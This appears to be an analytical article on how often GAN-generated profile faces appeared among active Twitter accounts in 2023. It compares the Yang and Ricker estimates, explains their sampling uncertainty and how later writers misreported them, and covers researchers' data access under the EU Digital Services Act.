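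*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports the highest score. Its 1,664 participants judged portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 alongside real photographs, and were right 85.2% of the time on average. Two thirds of the pictures in the pool were artificial, so answering "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. Even allowing for this, the participants did far better than those in the StyleGAN tests. The most useful clues were texture and a painted look. Accuracy declined with age, especially on phones.

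In other experiments, however, people struggled to identify pictures from new generators. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users averaged 54% on a deliberately difficult set of pictures, in which the artificial ones came from Midjourney. In the first experiment of *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants recognised only about 20% of the artificial pictures, which were ChatGPT portraits of people who do not exist. ChatGPT portraits were therefore used in one of the easiest tests and one of the hardest, which suggests that the choice and preparation of the pictures matter at least as much as the generator.

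All these participants knew some faces were fake and were looking for them. Social media users usually get no such warning, and they see a small picture next to a name and some text. Ricker and colleagues cite two experiments that came closer to this situation. In one, people judged whole profiles in an imitation of Twitter and were right 48.9% of the time. In the other, which used LinkedIn profiles, participants who had been told that some profiles were artificial still accepted 43% of the connection requests.

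## How common the profiles were: from 113 pictures to about 10,000 accounts

### From a sample of tweets to a daily total

Yang and colleagues drew RandomTwitter from a live feed of 1% of all public tweets. On 1 June 2023, they collected 285,747 tweets from 254,275 accounts. Both annotators considered 113 of the profile pictures likely or highly likely to be GAN-generated, including 54 that both considered highly likely.

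Dividing these numbers by the size of the sample gives the share of active accounts with a GAN face:

$$\frac{54}{254{,}275} \approx 0.021\% \qquad\qquad \frac{113}{254{,}275} \approx 0.044\%$$

That is between one account in 4,700 and one in 2,250.

To turn the percentages into a number of accounts, the researchers needed to know how many accounts post on a typical day. Jürgen Pfeffer and colleagues had collected all 375 million tweets from 21 September 2022 and found that 40,199,195 accounts had posted them. This is about 158 times the number of accounts in RandomTwitter, so the 54 profiles represent 8,537 accounts and the 113 represent 17,864. The "around 10,000" in the study's abstract is therefore near the lower end of this range, whose midpoint is about 13,000.

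The two ends of the range, 0.021% and 0.044%, come from applying two standards of judgement to the same pictures, so the range is not a confidence interval. The study reports no margin for sampling error. The table therefore adds rough 95% intervals, calculated by treating each number of GAN faces as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare, independent events.

| | Highly likely | Likely or highly likely |
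|---|---|---|
| Profiles in the sample | 54 | 113 |
| Share of accounts | 0.021% | 0.044% |
| 95% sampling interval (added here) | 0.016% to 0.028% | 0.037% to 0.053% |
| Share of tweets | 0.022% | 0.053% |
| Accounts per day | 8,537 | 17,864 |
| 95% sampling interval (added here) | 6,400 to 11,100 | 14,700 to 21,500 |

The intervals account only for random variation in which tweets the feed delivered, not for annotator mistakes or changes from one day to the next.

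The shares of tweets correspond to roughly 63 and 151 tweets. These shares are close to the shares of accounts, but this doesn't show that accounts with GAN faces posted about as often as others, because most accounts appear only once in such a small sample, however much they post.

### Is it a lower bound?

Yang and colleagues call the whole range a lower bound because their filter misses some heavily stretched or tilted pictures, and because they counted a profile only if both annotators were highly certain.

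The first reason applies to both ends of the range, although the filter probably missed only about one GAN face in twenty. The second applies only to the lower end, which is based on 54 pictures. For each of the other 59, at least one annotator saw a strong resemblance to a GAN face but no definite proof, and some of these pictures may show real people. So 0.021% is a cautious minimum, and 0.044% is closer to a best guess.

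Newer image generators raise the true number of artificial portraits. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were already available in June 2023, but nobody knows how many accounts used faces made with them.

The sampling method could have made the estimate too high or too low. A sample of tweets is more likely to include accounts that post a lot. If the researchers had recorded the feed all day, an account with one tweet that day would have had a 1% chance of being included, and an account with 50 tweets about a 39% chance.

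The researchers probably recorded for much less than a day. Pfeffer and colleagues counted 375 million tweets in a day, and one percent of that would be 3.75 million, 13 times the size of RandomTwitter. Unless traffic had fallen drastically in the meantime, RandomTwitter's 285,747 tweets amount to about two hours of the feed. The study gives only the date. With such a short recording, the account with 50 tweets would be almost 50 times as likely to appear as the account with one, and countries where it was night would be underrepresented.

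Whether this makes the estimate too high or too low depends on how often accounts with GAN faces post. Ricker and colleagues calculated each account's average number of tweets per day since it opened. The median was 0.95 for accounts with GAN faces and 3.68 for the rest, so a sample of tweets would tend to miss the typical GAN-face account. But the mean was slightly higher for accounts with GAN faces, at 12.89 compared with 11.47, because a minority of them posted enormous amounts, and a sample of tweets would include too many of these accounts.

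The multiplier adds uncertainty to the number of accounts but not to the percentages. It dates from eight months before the sample and from before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. If fewer accounts were posting by June 2023, the minimum estimate of 8,537 is too high.

The multiplier is also based only on accounts that posted that day. It leaves out people who just read, as well as fake accounts that were dormant or existed only to follow others. Over a week or a month, more accounts with GAN faces would have posted than on any one day.

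### Why the Ricker study found more

Ricker and colleagues used the same 1% feed, but for nine days in March 2023. They classified 7,723 of 14,989,385 profile pictures as generated, or 0.052%. Their sample had 59 times as many accounts as RandomTwitter, so chance hardly affects this figure. It also stays at 0.052% after correcting for the classifier's known errors by removing the estimated 1.4% of detections that were false and adding the roughly 3% of generated faces that it missed.

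Ricker and colleagues attribute their higher figure to better detection and to excluding accounts with Twitter's default profile picture. Yang and colleagues also mention the default pictures, but they say that the detection methods differed, without calling either one better.

Better detection explains little of the gap. Checking eye position would have missed only 440 of the 7,723 pictures. Without those 440, the share falls to 0.049%.

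Default pictures could explain most of the remaining difference from the higher Indiana figure, 0.044%. Leaving out accounts with default pictures makes the total smaller and the share of GAN faces larger. Neither team reported how many accounts had a default picture, but if about 9% of those that tweeted did, including them would lower 0.049% to 0.044%. To reach the lower Indiana figure, 0.021%, more than half of all tweeting accounts would need to have had a default picture, which is hard to believe.

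Another way to remove the default pictures is to count only pictures in which software found a face. Ruhr University Bochum's *How Common Are Fake Profile Pictures on Twitter?* (2024) reports that about 43% of the accounts in the Ricker study remained after this step, and the 7,723 detections make up 0.12% of those. In RandomTwitter, the software found a face in 35.7% of the pictures, and the 113 profiles also make up 0.12% of those. The match is partly luck, since the two teams used different face detectors and Ricker and colleagues also discarded very small faces. Still, it suggests that the two studies agree much more closely than their headline figures do.

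The lower Indiana figure is far below the Ricker result because it uses a stricter standard. It counts only the 54 pictures that showed clear signs of a GAN, whereas the Ricker classifier could flag a picture with no visible defect. The classifier's result should therefore be compared with the estimate based on the 113 pictures. The Ricker figure of 0.052% lies just inside the sampling interval for that estimate, so chance alone could explain the difference between them.

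A single network of 1,996 accounts, each with exactly 106 followers, also had a large effect on the Ricker figure. Without it, 5,727 accounts remain, or about 0.038%, which is inside the Indiana range. One operator could therefore raise the measured share of GAN faces on all of Twitter by about a third. This doesn't prove that the network caused the gap between the two estimates, because it may still have been active on 1 June, and the Indiana sample may contain other networks that nobody has removed.

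### A count of faces, not of scammers

Yang and colleagues described in detail what the TwitterGAN accounts did, but they published nothing about how the 113 profiles in RandomTwitter behaved. Those profiles came from a different source and were selected only by their pictures. Some may have belonged to scammers, and others to people who wanted to hide their faces. The figure of 10,000 is therefore an estimate of accounts with GAN faces, and it is unknown how many of them were fake or did any harm.

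This distinction is easy to miss in Menczer's article *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views*, published in October 2024, shortly before the US presidential election. Menczer described the 1,420 accounts and their scams, spam and coordinated messages, then wrote that at least 10,000 "accounts like these" were active every day. A reader would naturally assume that those 10,000 accounts behaved in the same way. The article was about influence campaigns by foreign governments, but the study had not traced any of its accounts to a government.

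Menczer also wrote that the estimate dated from before Musk dramatically cut the platform's trust and safety teams, but the sample comes from June 2023, seven months after Musk began laying off staff. Only the multiplier is older than the takeover. The estimate therefore can't serve as a baseline for changes in fake accounts under Musk, and neither can the Ricker figure. Ricker and colleagues suggest that generated profile pictures may have become more common after the takeover, but they had no earlier count to compare with.

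The Bochum announcement has a similar problem. Jonas Ricker said in it that many of the accounts were fake profiles that spread content such as political propaganda and conspiracy theories. He later said that the team could "only speculate" about what was going on, though it was fair to assume that some accounts existed to spread such content.

Later academic papers tend to omit the study's qualifications. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Disinformation*, a survey of research on online manipulation, that 0.021% to 0.044% of Twitter accounts have fake profile pictures. They leave out that the figure is a lower bound and covers only active accounts. "Fake" is also too broad, because it includes stolen photographs, which the study did not count. Ricker and colleagues correctly reported the figure as a lower bound for active accounts.

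### Can anyone repeat the count?

Both counts relied on free access to Twitter's data interface, which the company ended in 2023. Yang and colleagues wrote that this kept them from using their method to find and study more accounts. Ricker and colleagues wrote that the new limits hindered replication of their analysis. Other platforms also restricted access to their data. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024.

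In 2024, Yang and colleagues placed some hope in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law that requires very large online platforms to give eligible researchers access to public data. X did not comply, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million in the first non-compliance decision under the law. X's terms of service prohibited researchers from scraping, or automatically copying, public pages, and its official application procedure created further obstacles, according to Pingen in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The fine also covered X's advertising archive and its paid blue checkmarks, which the Commission found deceptive. Researchers' access accounted for €40 million of the fine, according to Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*.

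X then proposed changes, and the Commission accepted them on 15 July 2026, as Reuters' *EU accepts action plan by Elon Musk's X to become more transparent* reported. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists free access to public data, faster screening of applications, and new terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape. X has until mid-January 2027 to put the plan into practice, and an outside audit follows. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, considered the plan insufficient. The United States has announced that it will join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

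Even if X keeps its promises, researchers may not get the data they need for a new count. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without saying what "appropriate" means. Permission to scrape won't help much if X blocks the scraping software. Scraping is also a poor substitute for the old feed, because researchers have to decide which pages to copy, whereas the feed provided a random sample of tweets.

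The official channels that other platforms give researchers leave out many posts. Bekavac and Palmieri compared the posts that Instagram and TikTok displayed to test accounts with the posts that researchers could retrieve through these channels. Instagram's minimum follower requirement alone excluded 49.35% of the posts. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. Similar restrictions on X would be especially damaging to a count of GAN faces, because many of the accounts in the Ricker study had few followers or were soon suspended.

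Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either count in 2025 or 2026. In 2026, Malkamäki and colleagues cited nothing newer than the two estimates from 2023 data.

The closest recent work, *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify images attached to tweets about the US election from July to September 2024. GPT-4o labeled about 12% of them AI-generated. That is more than 200 times the share of GAN faces in the Ricker study, but these were images posted about an election, including openly artificial ones, rather than profile pictures.

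Chen and colleagues did include 400 TwitterGAN portraits in the test set for their detector, which scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines recall with the share of detections that were correct. But half of the test images were artificial, whereas perhaps one in 2,000 profile pictures is a GAN face. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged even 4% of the other pictures would produce about 80 false alarms for every GAN face. A new count would again need a more accurate detector, or people to check the results by hand.
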